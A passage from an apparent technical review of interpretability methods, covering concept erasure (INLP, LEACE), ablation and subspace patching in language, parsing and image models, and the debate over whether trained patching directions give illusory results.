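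The random controls are also too mild, because they match the number of deleted directions but not the size of the change. In the version with hidden words, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that hidden states kept an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals after 41 random directions were deleted. Removing dependency labels left a similarity of 0.89 with LEACE and 0.81 with mean projection. Random changes of equal size would be a fairer control. The published figures come from single runs, although the researchers report similar results in others.

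### When later layers restore the property

A property deleted from one layer can reappear in later ones. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. They lost between 17 and 46 points when the deletion was in an upper layer. A later layer can rebuild a property from neighbouring tokens or from information that a linear deletion leaves behind. Position should be especially easy to restore, since attention with a relative bias receives distances again in every layer.

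Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer of several text-generating models, an approach they call *concept scrubbing*. They worked from the first layer to the last and fitted each erasure to hidden states that the earlier erasures had changed. Each erasure alters the input to later layers, so erasures fitted separately might fail.

Removing part of speech with LEACE raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletions left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the information LEACE removed. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.24. But in Pythia 12B, LEACE raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only word frequencies. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so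 some of the increase must have another cause.

### A deletion that should have mattered

In most of these experiments, nobody knows in advance whether the model needs the property. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses a task where the answer depends on two known properties. The model takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first. The second sentence replaces one noun phrase in the first with a more general, more specific or unrelated one.

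The first property is this *lexical relation* between the two phrases. The second is *monotonicity*, the direction in which the context allows a replacement. "She owns a poodle" implies "she owns a dog", but negation reverses the direction, so "she owns no dog" implies "she owns no poodle". The two properties together determine the right answer.

Rozanova and colleagues applied INLP to the final vector that the answer classifier receives. They deleted each property, then the combination of both, and finally the correct answer. The table gives the changes in percentage points for two RoBERTa models that solved the task with about 80% accuracy. One was also trained on the HELP dataset, and the other is a variant labelled "double-finetuning".

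| Deleted | HELP model: probe | HELP model: task | Double-finetuning: probe | Double-finetuning: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical relation | −40.35 | +0.06 | −36.49 | +0.11 |
| Monotonicity | −46.22 | −0.09 | −43.28 | 0.00 |
| Both combined | −43.95 | +0.32 | −49.56 | −1.67 |
| Correct answer | −37.49 | −1.57 | −24.94 | −16.53 |

In the HELP model, deleting the lexical relation lowered the probe's accuracy from 81% to 40% but had almost no effect on task performance. By the usual logic of amnesic probing, this would mean that the model does not use the relation. The same logic would imply that it does not use the other property or even the correct answer.

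The three other models solved the task only about 46% to 57% of the time, so they are a weaker test. Some of their scores rose after a deletion, by up to 13.68 points.

Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too little because it removes few directions per round when a property has only two or three categories. They also suggest that the vectors store the information redundantly. Their figures support the idea that the deletion was incomplete. After they used INLP to remove the correct answer from the HELP model's vectors, a new linear probe predicted it only 41% of the time, but the model's classifier still predicted it 78% of the time. They treat that classifier as linear. If it is, its accuracy shows that the answer was still linearly readable and that the probe failed to find it.

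The deletion was probably incomplete in the double-finetuning model as well. Relation and monotonicity together determine the answer, so giving every combination of them the same mean vector would also give every answer the same mean. A complete linear erasure of the combination would therefore erase the answer too, and should lower accuracy by roughly as much as erasing the answer directly. It lowered accuracy by 1.67 points, compared with 16.53 for the answer. INLP stops when its probes stop working, which can happen because they have too many categories and too few examples.

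### Keeping only the selected directions

Rozanova and colleagues then reversed the test. *Mnestic probing* keeps the directions that INLP selected and deletes everything else:

x″ = Px

The researchers added the directions in the order INLP had found them and measured task accuracy after each round. With the directions for the correct answer or for the combined properties, accuracy rose steeply at once, much faster than with random directions. The directions for lexical relation produced nearly as sharp a rise. With the directions for monotonicity, accuracy did not rise dramatically faster than with random directions, and the researchers did not conclude that the classifier depends on monotonicity.

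A mnestic test needs random baselines because adding enough directions, even random ones, eventually restores the original vector. Three random directions sometimes matched the full model's accuracy, while other random choices did far worse. A single random draw could make the selected directions look useless or impressive by chance, so the test should compare them with many random subspaces of the same size.

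The best direction to keep can differ from the best one to delete. In the two-coordinate example, keeping only the probe's direction, (1, −1), preserves y exactly. Keeping only the covariance direction, (1, 0), leaves y + n, from which a probe recovers y with an R² of 0.1. The probe's direction is therefore the better one to keep, even though the covariance direction is the one to delete. INLP selects directions that classifiers can use to predict the property, which may partly explain why the mnestic results were clearer.

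A good mnestic result shows that the selected directions are enough for the classifier to do the task, but they may not be necessary, because other directions may work equally well. The selected directions may also encode properties correlated with the intended one.

### What deletion leaves behind

Linear erasure removes a property only in the form the researcher specified. Suppose the hidden states trace one full circle from the beginning of a text to its end, with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), where θ grows in proportion to position. Position covaries with the sine but not with the cosine, which falls until the middle of the text and then rises. LEACE fitted to position as a single number therefore deletes only the sine. The cosine still narrows a token's position to two places equally far from the middle.

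Erasing position as a set of categories prevents this, because it makes the mean vector the same at every position. With one category per position, a long text could require removing hundreds of directions. But Song and Zhong estimated that GPT-2's mean vectors for different positions lie mostly in about 11 dimensions, so removing those would erase most of the information about absolute position that linear probes can find.

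A property can also remain recoverable within groups after erasure. Suppose one coordinate equals y for nouns and −y for verbs, where y is position measured from the middle of the text. If nouns and verbs are equally common and spread over the text in the same way, the coordinate's overall covariance with position is zero, so LEACE does not change it. A linear probe can still recover position perfectly among nouns. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes a condition that holds over the whole dataset from one that must hold within each group. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed the problem in 2020, and in some of their experiments they trained each round's classifier on people from a single profession.

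Nonlinear probes can recover information that linear probes miss after a subspace is removed. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 49.3% accuracy, but a small network with one hidden layer reached 85.0%. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information is impractical unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the vectors could hold the property in encrypted form.

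Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to block nonlinear probes by making the whole distribution of vectors match across categories, not just the means. Their method searches for a subspace in which the distributions look alike and deletes the rest. The strongest version of the method first runs LEACE to remove the linear signal.

One test of this method used BERT vectors of short biographies, from which a nonlinear probe could predict a person's gender with 99.4% accuracy. Keeping 150 dimensions reduced this to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, but accuracy in predicting the person's occupation also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, both accuracies fell to 54.1%.

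Such a large deletion brings back the main difficulty with INLP, since the network's performance could drop because of the other information removed. The method also works only for categories, so position would first have to be binned. Saillenfest and Lemberger call nonlinear erasure largely an open problem, and it is still hard to use it to isolate what a network needs.

### How to read a null result

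When a deletion leaves the network's output unchanged, the network may not use the property, but there are three other explanations.

The deletion may have removed too little. If a new probe beats guessing, some of the property remains, but the work of Rozanova and colleagues suggests that a failed probe doesn't prove the deletion was complete. Measuring the remaining covariance on held-out data is a useful second check because it requires no training. Another is a positive control, in which the researcher deletes something the output certainly depends on and confirms that performance collapses. Rozanova and colleagues deleted the correct answer as their control. This barely affected the HELP model's performance on the task, so we can conclude little from that model's null results for lexical relation and monotonicity.

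If the covariance with the property is zero, no linear copy of the property remains in the altered vector, but the network may have other copies at different tokens or in parts that the deletion did not touch. Barez and colleagues warn that redundant information or alternative pathways can preserve behaviour. In a split encoder, for example, erasing absolute position from the semantic block would leave the much better copy in the positional block, so the network could still depend on position even if its word predictions stayed the same.

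The altered vector may still encode the property nonlinearly. A nonlinear probe can test for this. If the probe recovers the property, later layers might still have access to it, because they are also nonlinear.

Even if a researcher rules out all three, the result applies only to the layer and task they tested. Elazar and colleagues found that deleting phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer had little effect, and suggested that BERT might process them earlier. When they deleted the boundaries from earlier layers in the version with hidden words, the middle layers, 5 to 7, mattered most. Similarly, the double-finetuning model may have combined lexical relation and monotonicity into an answer before its final vector. The classifier would then need neither property separately, even though the model had needed both to reach the answer.

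## Switching off or exchanging a subspace while the model runs

Researchers can test whether a network uses part of its hidden states by switching that part off during a run (ablation) or by giving it the value it has on another input (patching). Patching results are hard to interpret when researchers train the subspace they exchange. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that exchanging a trained direction often changes the output more than exchanging the whole hidden state, and they attribute most of the excess to the training objective.

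### A parser that keeps position and content apart

In *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder*, Kitaev and Klein (2018) built a parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested phrases. Its encoder is a transformer with eight layers, each with eight attention heads. They tested the parser on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, which linguists had parsed by hand. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that it finds.

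The basic version adds a position vector to each word's embedding. If a query is the sum of a content part and a position part, and a key is too, their dot product has four terms:

q·k = q_c·k_c + q_p·k_p + q_c·k_p + q_p·k_c

The last two terms compare content with position. With them, a network could learn that "the" always attends to the fifth word, which is rarely useful and makes overfitting more likely.

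Concatenating the two vectors is not enough to remove these terms, because the next weight matrix can mix them again. Kitaev and Klein therefore also replaced every weight matrix with two separate ones:

W = [W_c, 0; 0, W_p]

W_c acts only on the content half and W_p only on the position half. The feed-forward step is also split in two. These splits remove about half of the parameters, which might have helped by itself. A control therefore kept the zeros in the matrices but added the word and position vectors together at the input, so both halves of its vectors held a mixture of word and position.

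| Word and position vectors | Weight matrices | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Full | 92.67 |
| Concatenated | Full | 92.60 |
| Added | Two separate blocks | 92.63 |
| Concatenated | Two separate blocks | 93.15 |

Neither change helped alone, but together they raised the score by about half a point.

The parser's attention step closely resembles the one in Lequeu and colleagues' split encoder, since both halves contribute a dot product to one shared set of weights. But the parser's feed-forward step cannot copy position into the content half, so position can get there only through the shared attention weights, or through normalisation if it is applied to both halves together.

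### Ablation compared with retraining

Kitaev and Klein then took the trained parser and set one of the two dot products to zero, in all layers or in some of them:

| Content term active in | Position term active in | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 layers | All 8 layers | 93.15 |
| All 8 layers | None | 72.45 |
| None | All 8 layers | 90.84 |
| First 4 layers | All 8 layers | 91.77 |
| Last 4 layers | All 8 layers | 92.82 |

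Removing the position term lowered performance by 20.70 points, compared with 2.31 for the content term. Content-based attention mattered more in the later layers. Keeping it only in the last four layers lowered performance by 0.33 points, compared with 1.38 for keeping it only in the first four.

The architecture explains the large loss. Without the position term, the attention weights depend only on content. By Li's proof about reordered tokens, the content half then contains no word order, apart from any leak through normalisation. The position half still holds each word's index, and the parser combines the two halves when it scores phrases, which may be why it still reached 72.45.

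In a separate experiment, Kitaev and Klein trained a parser whose queries and keys came only from position vectors, though its values still carried content. It scored just 0.27 points below the basic parser, whereas ablation caused a loss of 2.31 points. These results are compatible because a network trained without content-based attention can learn other ways to parse, while ablation removes something that an already trained parser learned to rely on.

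The two parsers also differ in design: the retrained one adds its position vectors, while the ablated one keeps them separate. A direct comparison of ablation with retraining would require retraining the ablated parser without its content term.

Ablation can also remove more than the researcher intended. Kitaev and Klein limited the trained parser's attention to nearby words to test how much it relied on distant ones. With a limit of ten words, the score fell to 89.83. But some heads almost always attended to the token at the start of the sentence, perhaps as a place to pool information or a default target. When Kitaev and Klein exempted the first two and last two tokens from the limit, the score rose to 92.20. Most of the original drop therefore came from blocking attention to these few tokens.

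### Position channels in image networks

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a *channel*, a grid of responses. Many such networks then apply *global average pooling*, which averages each channel over its grid and leaves one number per channel. These averages can still encode location, because a channel that responds only to objects on the left has a higher average when an object is there.

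In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained a network to name the cell from its pooled channels. The network was 100% accurate on 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 grids, which shows that pooled channels can hold location. This network was trained to locate the photograph, but Islam and colleagues report that location can also be recovered from networks pretrained on other tasks.

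In a second network, they randomly shuffled the channels between pooling and the final linear layer. The shuffle must have changed from one input to the next, since the linear layer could have learned to undo a fixed one. They trained networks with and without shuffling to name either the cell or the photograph's class. These are the accuracies with zero padding, the usual way of filling in the image border:

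| Task | Grid | Without shuffling | With shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 3×3 | 100% | 78.8% |
| | 5×5 | 100% | 37.8% |
| | 7×7 | 100% | 21.4% |
| Object class | 3×3 | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| | 5×5 | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| | 7×7 | 82.1% | 69.9% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that position depends on the order of the channels and that meaning largely doesn't. However, the location task has 9, 25 or 49 possible answers, while the object task always has 10. The fairest comparison is on the 3×3 grid, where location accuracy with shuffling was higher than object accuracy. Shuffling still reduced location accuracy more, by 21.2 points compared with 9.0 for objects, but the difference was much smaller than on the larger grids. The object networks also trained for five times as many passes through the data.

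Islam and colleagues then tested whether DeepLabv3 uses its position channels. This network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They ran each image and its mirror image through the network, ranked the 2,048 channels by how much their pooled values differed between the two, and set the top channels to zero. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, divided by their combined area and averaged over classes. It was 74.0% before they zeroed any channels.

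| Channels set to zero | Highest-ranked position channels | Random channels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| 500 | 64.7% | 70.5% |

Mirroring an image changes more than position, because filters can respond differently to left-facing and right-facing shapes. Islam and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking with mirrored filters and found a similar pattern. But channels with large values also tend to show large differences, so setting them to zero would remove more of the vector than setting the same number of random channels to zero.

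A further test largely avoids this problem. Islam and colleagues selected channels that responded most to pedestrians on the left and others that responded most to those on the right. Setting ten left channels to zero lowered the score in the left half of the image by 0.6 points, compared with 0.08 for ten right channels. The effect is small, but both sets of channels were selected the same way, so this test is better evidence that the network uses these channels for a particular region.

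### Zero, mean and resampled values

An ablated component still needs some value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it may be far from anything the network normally produces. *Mean ablation* uses the component's average over many inputs. *Resampled ablation* uses its value on another input, chosen at random. If the component has mean μ and variance σ², the average squared change is

zero: μ² + σ²

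mean: σ²

resampled: 2σ²

Suppose a component is 9 or 11 with equal probability, so its mean is 10. The average squared change is 101 if the component is set to zero, 1 if it is replaced with its mean, and 2 if it is exchanged for its value on another, independently chosen input. Setting it to zero therefore mostly removes a constant that the later layers were trained with, rather than the difference between 9 and 11, which carries the information. This is a concern for the image experiment, because the channels of such a network are never negative and many will have means well above zero. Replacing the channels with their means would test more directly whether the network depends on the information about position.

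Setting the position term to zero is less arbitrary in the parser, because adding the same constant to all of a token's attention scores does not change the softmax weights. Replacing the term with its average over all the words the token can attend to would therefore give the same weights as setting it to zero.

A mean can also be an unusual value. Along their main directions, the position vectors in BERT trace circles, and the mean of the points on a circle is its centre, where no position lies. Resampling always supplies a value that occurs, but that value may not fit the rest of the vector. For example, a token near the beginning of a text could receive the position of one near the end.

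Resampling also gives the network wrong information instead of none. Suppose position decides between two equally likely answers. A network without positional information would be right half the time, but one that received the opposite position every time would always be wrong. A larger loss from resampling than from mean ablation therefore does not mean that mean ablation underestimates how much the network depends on the component.

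### Exchanging a subspace between two inputs

Patching makes use of the wrong information. The researcher runs the model on a *source* input, stores a hidden state, and runs the model again on a *base* input with some of the stored values inserted. If P projects onto a subspace, the patched state is

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

For a single direction v of length 1, this becomes

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

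If h_base = (3, 1, 2) and h_source = (5, 0, 4), exchanging the first coordinate gives (5, 1, 2). Exchanging the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3.5, 1.5, 2). This vector has the source's component along the diagonal and the base's components in all perpendicular directions.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that some researchers also call patching "resample ablation". The two differ mainly in how researchers choose the source input. Any random input will do for ablation, but for patching they choose inputs that differ in a known property and predict how the output should change if the subspace carries that property.

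In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used patching to separate position from content in CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained on code. The model reads which objects are in which boxes, then reads changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and must complete "Box 1 contains the". Earlier research had suggested that models find an object by its place in the order of phrases, with some attention heads passing this place to others that then retrieve the object.

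Tang and colleagues made a source text by shuffling the phrases of the base text and replacing every object with a new one. Suppose the right answer is in the first phrase of the base and the third phrase of the source. If a patch at the last token carries the object's identity, the model should name the source's object. If it carries position, the model should name the object in the third phrase of the base. That object is a wrong answer for the base and does not occur in the source, so naming it is strong evidence that the patch carries position.

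To find the relevant subspace, they divided the hidden state into its principal components and learned a mask m, with one entry between 0 and 1 for each component. Training rewarded masks that made the model choose the object predicted by position and penalised the sum of the entries, so that the mask kept few components. With e_k for the k-th component, this amounts to

h′ = h_base + Σ_k m_k (e_k·(h_source − h_base)) e_k

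Patching whole hidden states in the middle layers made the model choose objects by their place in the source, and patching only the learned subspaces had nearly the same effect. Tang and colleagues trained one mask on objects from the opening description and another on objects from "put" sentences. Each mask worked about as well on the other kind of object. The model uses mostly different attention heads for the two kinds of sentence early in the computation, but it seems to pass position through the same subspace for both.

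Position here means a phrase's place among other phrases, not a token's index. The model also seems to use position as part of a retrieval method that starts late. At the last token, linear probes predicted whether an object mentioned in the text was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant objects once the text specifies the queried box, rather than updating a record of all the boxes as it processes the text.

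### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Patching a trained direction can produce the predicted output even if the network does not normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues explain this as a combination of two directions. The *disconnected* direction varies with the property, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The *dormant* direction could change the output, but it has about the same value on every input. Patching either one alone has no effect. Patching a direction halfway between them takes the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction and adds part of it to the dormant one, which changes the output.

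Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It turns x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third coordinate carries the signal, the first is disconnected, and the second is dormant. If x = 1 for the base and x = 5 for the source, patching the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1, which is also 5. The output is the same as if the patch had replaced x, although the third coordinate still has its old value.

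Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the task from Huang and Hahn's tests in which the model must answer "Mary" rather than repeat "John". Earlier work had traced the signal for the order of the names to attention heads in layers 7 and 8 and found that heads in later layers use it to copy the right name. The feed-forward step in layer 8 seemed to play almost no part.

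To find directions for the order of the names, they used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a subspace so that patching it produces the desired output. They trained one direction inside the feed-forward step and another in the hidden state after layer 8. Both patches used values from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model scores the two names equally on average, and above that it scores the wrong one higher.

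| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that affects the next matrix | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained hidden-state direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that affects the copying heads | 127.5% | 63.1% |

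The last matrix of the feed-forward step maps its 3,072 activations to 768 coordinates, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on the output. Removing the part of the feed-forward direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect. The hidden-state direction kept most of its effect in the same kind of test, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of name order.

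They acknowledge that the feed-forward step might instead contain two real signals about name order that normally cancel out, and that the patch might change only one of them. They consider this unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction with DAS after replacing the feed-forward weights with random ones. Random weights can't have learned anything about names, so this result is strong evidence that a successful patch doesn't by itself show that the patched component stores the property.

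### The reply and its counterexample

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They regard the directions as facts about how the network's representations are arranged. Inputs naturally cause variation in directions that later steps ignore, so a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part.

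They argue that the test for disconnected parts would reject even the third coordinate of the copying network. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Using only the second vector in the patching formula changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of from 1 to 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

However, the formula requires a direction of length 1, and this vector has a length of only 0.45. After rescaling, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues rescaled their directions, and expect rescaling to make the result worse, but in this network it removes the objection. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because the network has only one output and the part of any direction that affects it lies along the same line, so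 this toy network can't be used to check whether the test works. In GPT-2's feed-forward step, 768 dimensions affect the output, and the test can distinguish between directions.

Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They also point out that a large relative reduction can leave the answer unchanged. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name falls by about 50%, but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argue that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since three components with this effect could change it together.

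Another objection concerns an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only produce one particular answer, and that it should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones. Makelov and colleagues did use new names, places and sentence templates in the name-order tests.

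Wu and colleagues also repeated the name-order search in more places. A direction trained on any single attention head in layer 8 changed none of the answers as predicted. Training on the two heads that earlier work had identified as most important changed less than 20% of the answers as predicted, and that share kept rising as more heads were included. The information may therefore be spread over several heads, so testing one head at a time would miss it.

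Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden state would make the illusory direction look genuine and the genuine one look illusory. Restricted probes depend on coordinates in the same way. Their argument about GPT-2 relies on a boundary that the architecture fixes, the one between the feed-forward step and the rest of the network.

### Why a part can do more than the whole

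In Makelov and colleagues' table, even the hidden-state direction that they consider faithful had a larger effect than the whole hidden state. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate. If the output is approximately linear over the change, then

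effect of the whole state = w·Δ

effect of a direction d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

For any complete set of perpendicular directions of length 1, the separate effects add up to the effect of the whole:

Σ_k (w·d_k)(d_k·Δ) = w·Δ

One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others, taken together, move the output back.

Suppose the input changes only the first coordinate, so that Δ = (1, 0), and the output depends equally on both, so that w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w is about (0.92, 0.38), and its effect is

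1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207

The perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The patch along the halfway direction changes the second coordinate by 0.354, although neither the input nor a patch of the whole state changes that coordinate. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

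When w is the same for every pair of inputs, the largest possible effect depends on the angle θ between Δ and w:

largest effect / effect of the whole = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 60 degrees, a single direction can have 1.5 times the effect of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output in tasks with two possible answers, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. A trained direction can therefore usually have a much larger effect than the whole state.

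### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters on 90 tasks. They first patched the last hidden state before the output. All information from the input reaches the output through this state, so replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, which they call the total effect.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer. With this objective, the trained direction had an effect significantly larger than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. Training from the same initial directions in the same networks to match the total effect instead gave a median distance from it of 3.0%, so the objective must account for the difference.

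Replacing the state at one token usually has less than the total effect, because information also flows through other tokens. In six smaller models, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effect of replacing the state only along a trained direction with that of replacing the whole state, at 18,221 combinations of layer and place in the sentence. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 combinations (90%), where the median difference was 0.14 times the total effect.

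Intervening on a trained direction changed the output at 4,300 places where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect.

Much of the excess came from changes in attention. A trained direction can make the last token attend more strongly to the patched token, even when patching the whole state would leave that attention unchanged. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their base values, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while the whole-state patches kept 90% of their summed effect.

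The excess over the whole state's effect doesn't require training. The average difference between the source and base states, used as a direction, had 0.88 times the effect of the whole state when summed over places. The average gradient had 0.93 times the effect, and the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times.

The same problem affects published rankings of methods for locating information. CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, ranks methods by the size of their effects. In CausalGym's published results, DAS scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a coding error that had lowered the other methods' scores on 19 of 29 tasks. After they corrected it, probes and average differences came close to whole-state patching on those tasks, while DAS remained above it. The lead DAS holds therefore shows that it finds directions with large effects,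 but these may not be where the network keeps the information.

### Checking a patch against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check in three steps for any trained direction:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Divide the trained direction's effect by this number. If the ratio is above 1, don't count the excess as further evidence that the information is there.
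3. If patching the whole state has no positive effect, don't take the trained direction's effect as evidence that the network uses this place.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The table shows their results for a small Qwen model reading "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", scaled so that the total effect is 1.

| Patched place | Trained direction | Whole state | Ratio | Lost when attention is fixed |
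|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | About 0 | – | 88% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The trained direction alone would make "cherished" in layer 10 look more important than "sweet" in layer 8, but patching the whole state gives the opposite order.

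The check measures the size of an effect and can't establish that a direction represents the intended property. Makelov and colleagues' hidden-state direction fails the check because its effect (140.7%) exceeds that of the whole state (123.6%), but it passed their other tests. Whole-state patching shows only the net effect, so if two genuine signals in a hidden state have opposite effects, the state may appear unimportant even though the network uses both. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether such cases should count as illusions.

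Tang and colleagues' position subspace does well in this comparison. They trained it to change the output, but in their plots its effect stayed close to that of the whole hidden state, with little sign of exceeding it.

A block that the designer reserves for position has an advantage over any trained subspace, because nobody chose it for its effect on the output. For a hidden state [p; s], the same approximation gives

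effect of the whole state = w_p·Δ_p + w_s·Δ_s

Exchanging the positional block p can still have a larger effect than exchanging the whole state, but only if exchanging the semantic block s moves the output in the opposite direction. To test this in Lequeu and colleagues' encoder, a researcher could place the same passage after two introductions of different lengths, exchange p, s and the whole state between the two runs, and measure how the encoder's predictions for hidden words change. The introductions should be as uninformative as possible, since a difference in their content would also affect the hidden states. If exchanging p had an effect of 1.3 and exchanging s had an effect of −0.3, relative to an effect of 1 for the whole state, the semantic block would be counteracting part of the change in position. A test of the positional block alone would miss this.
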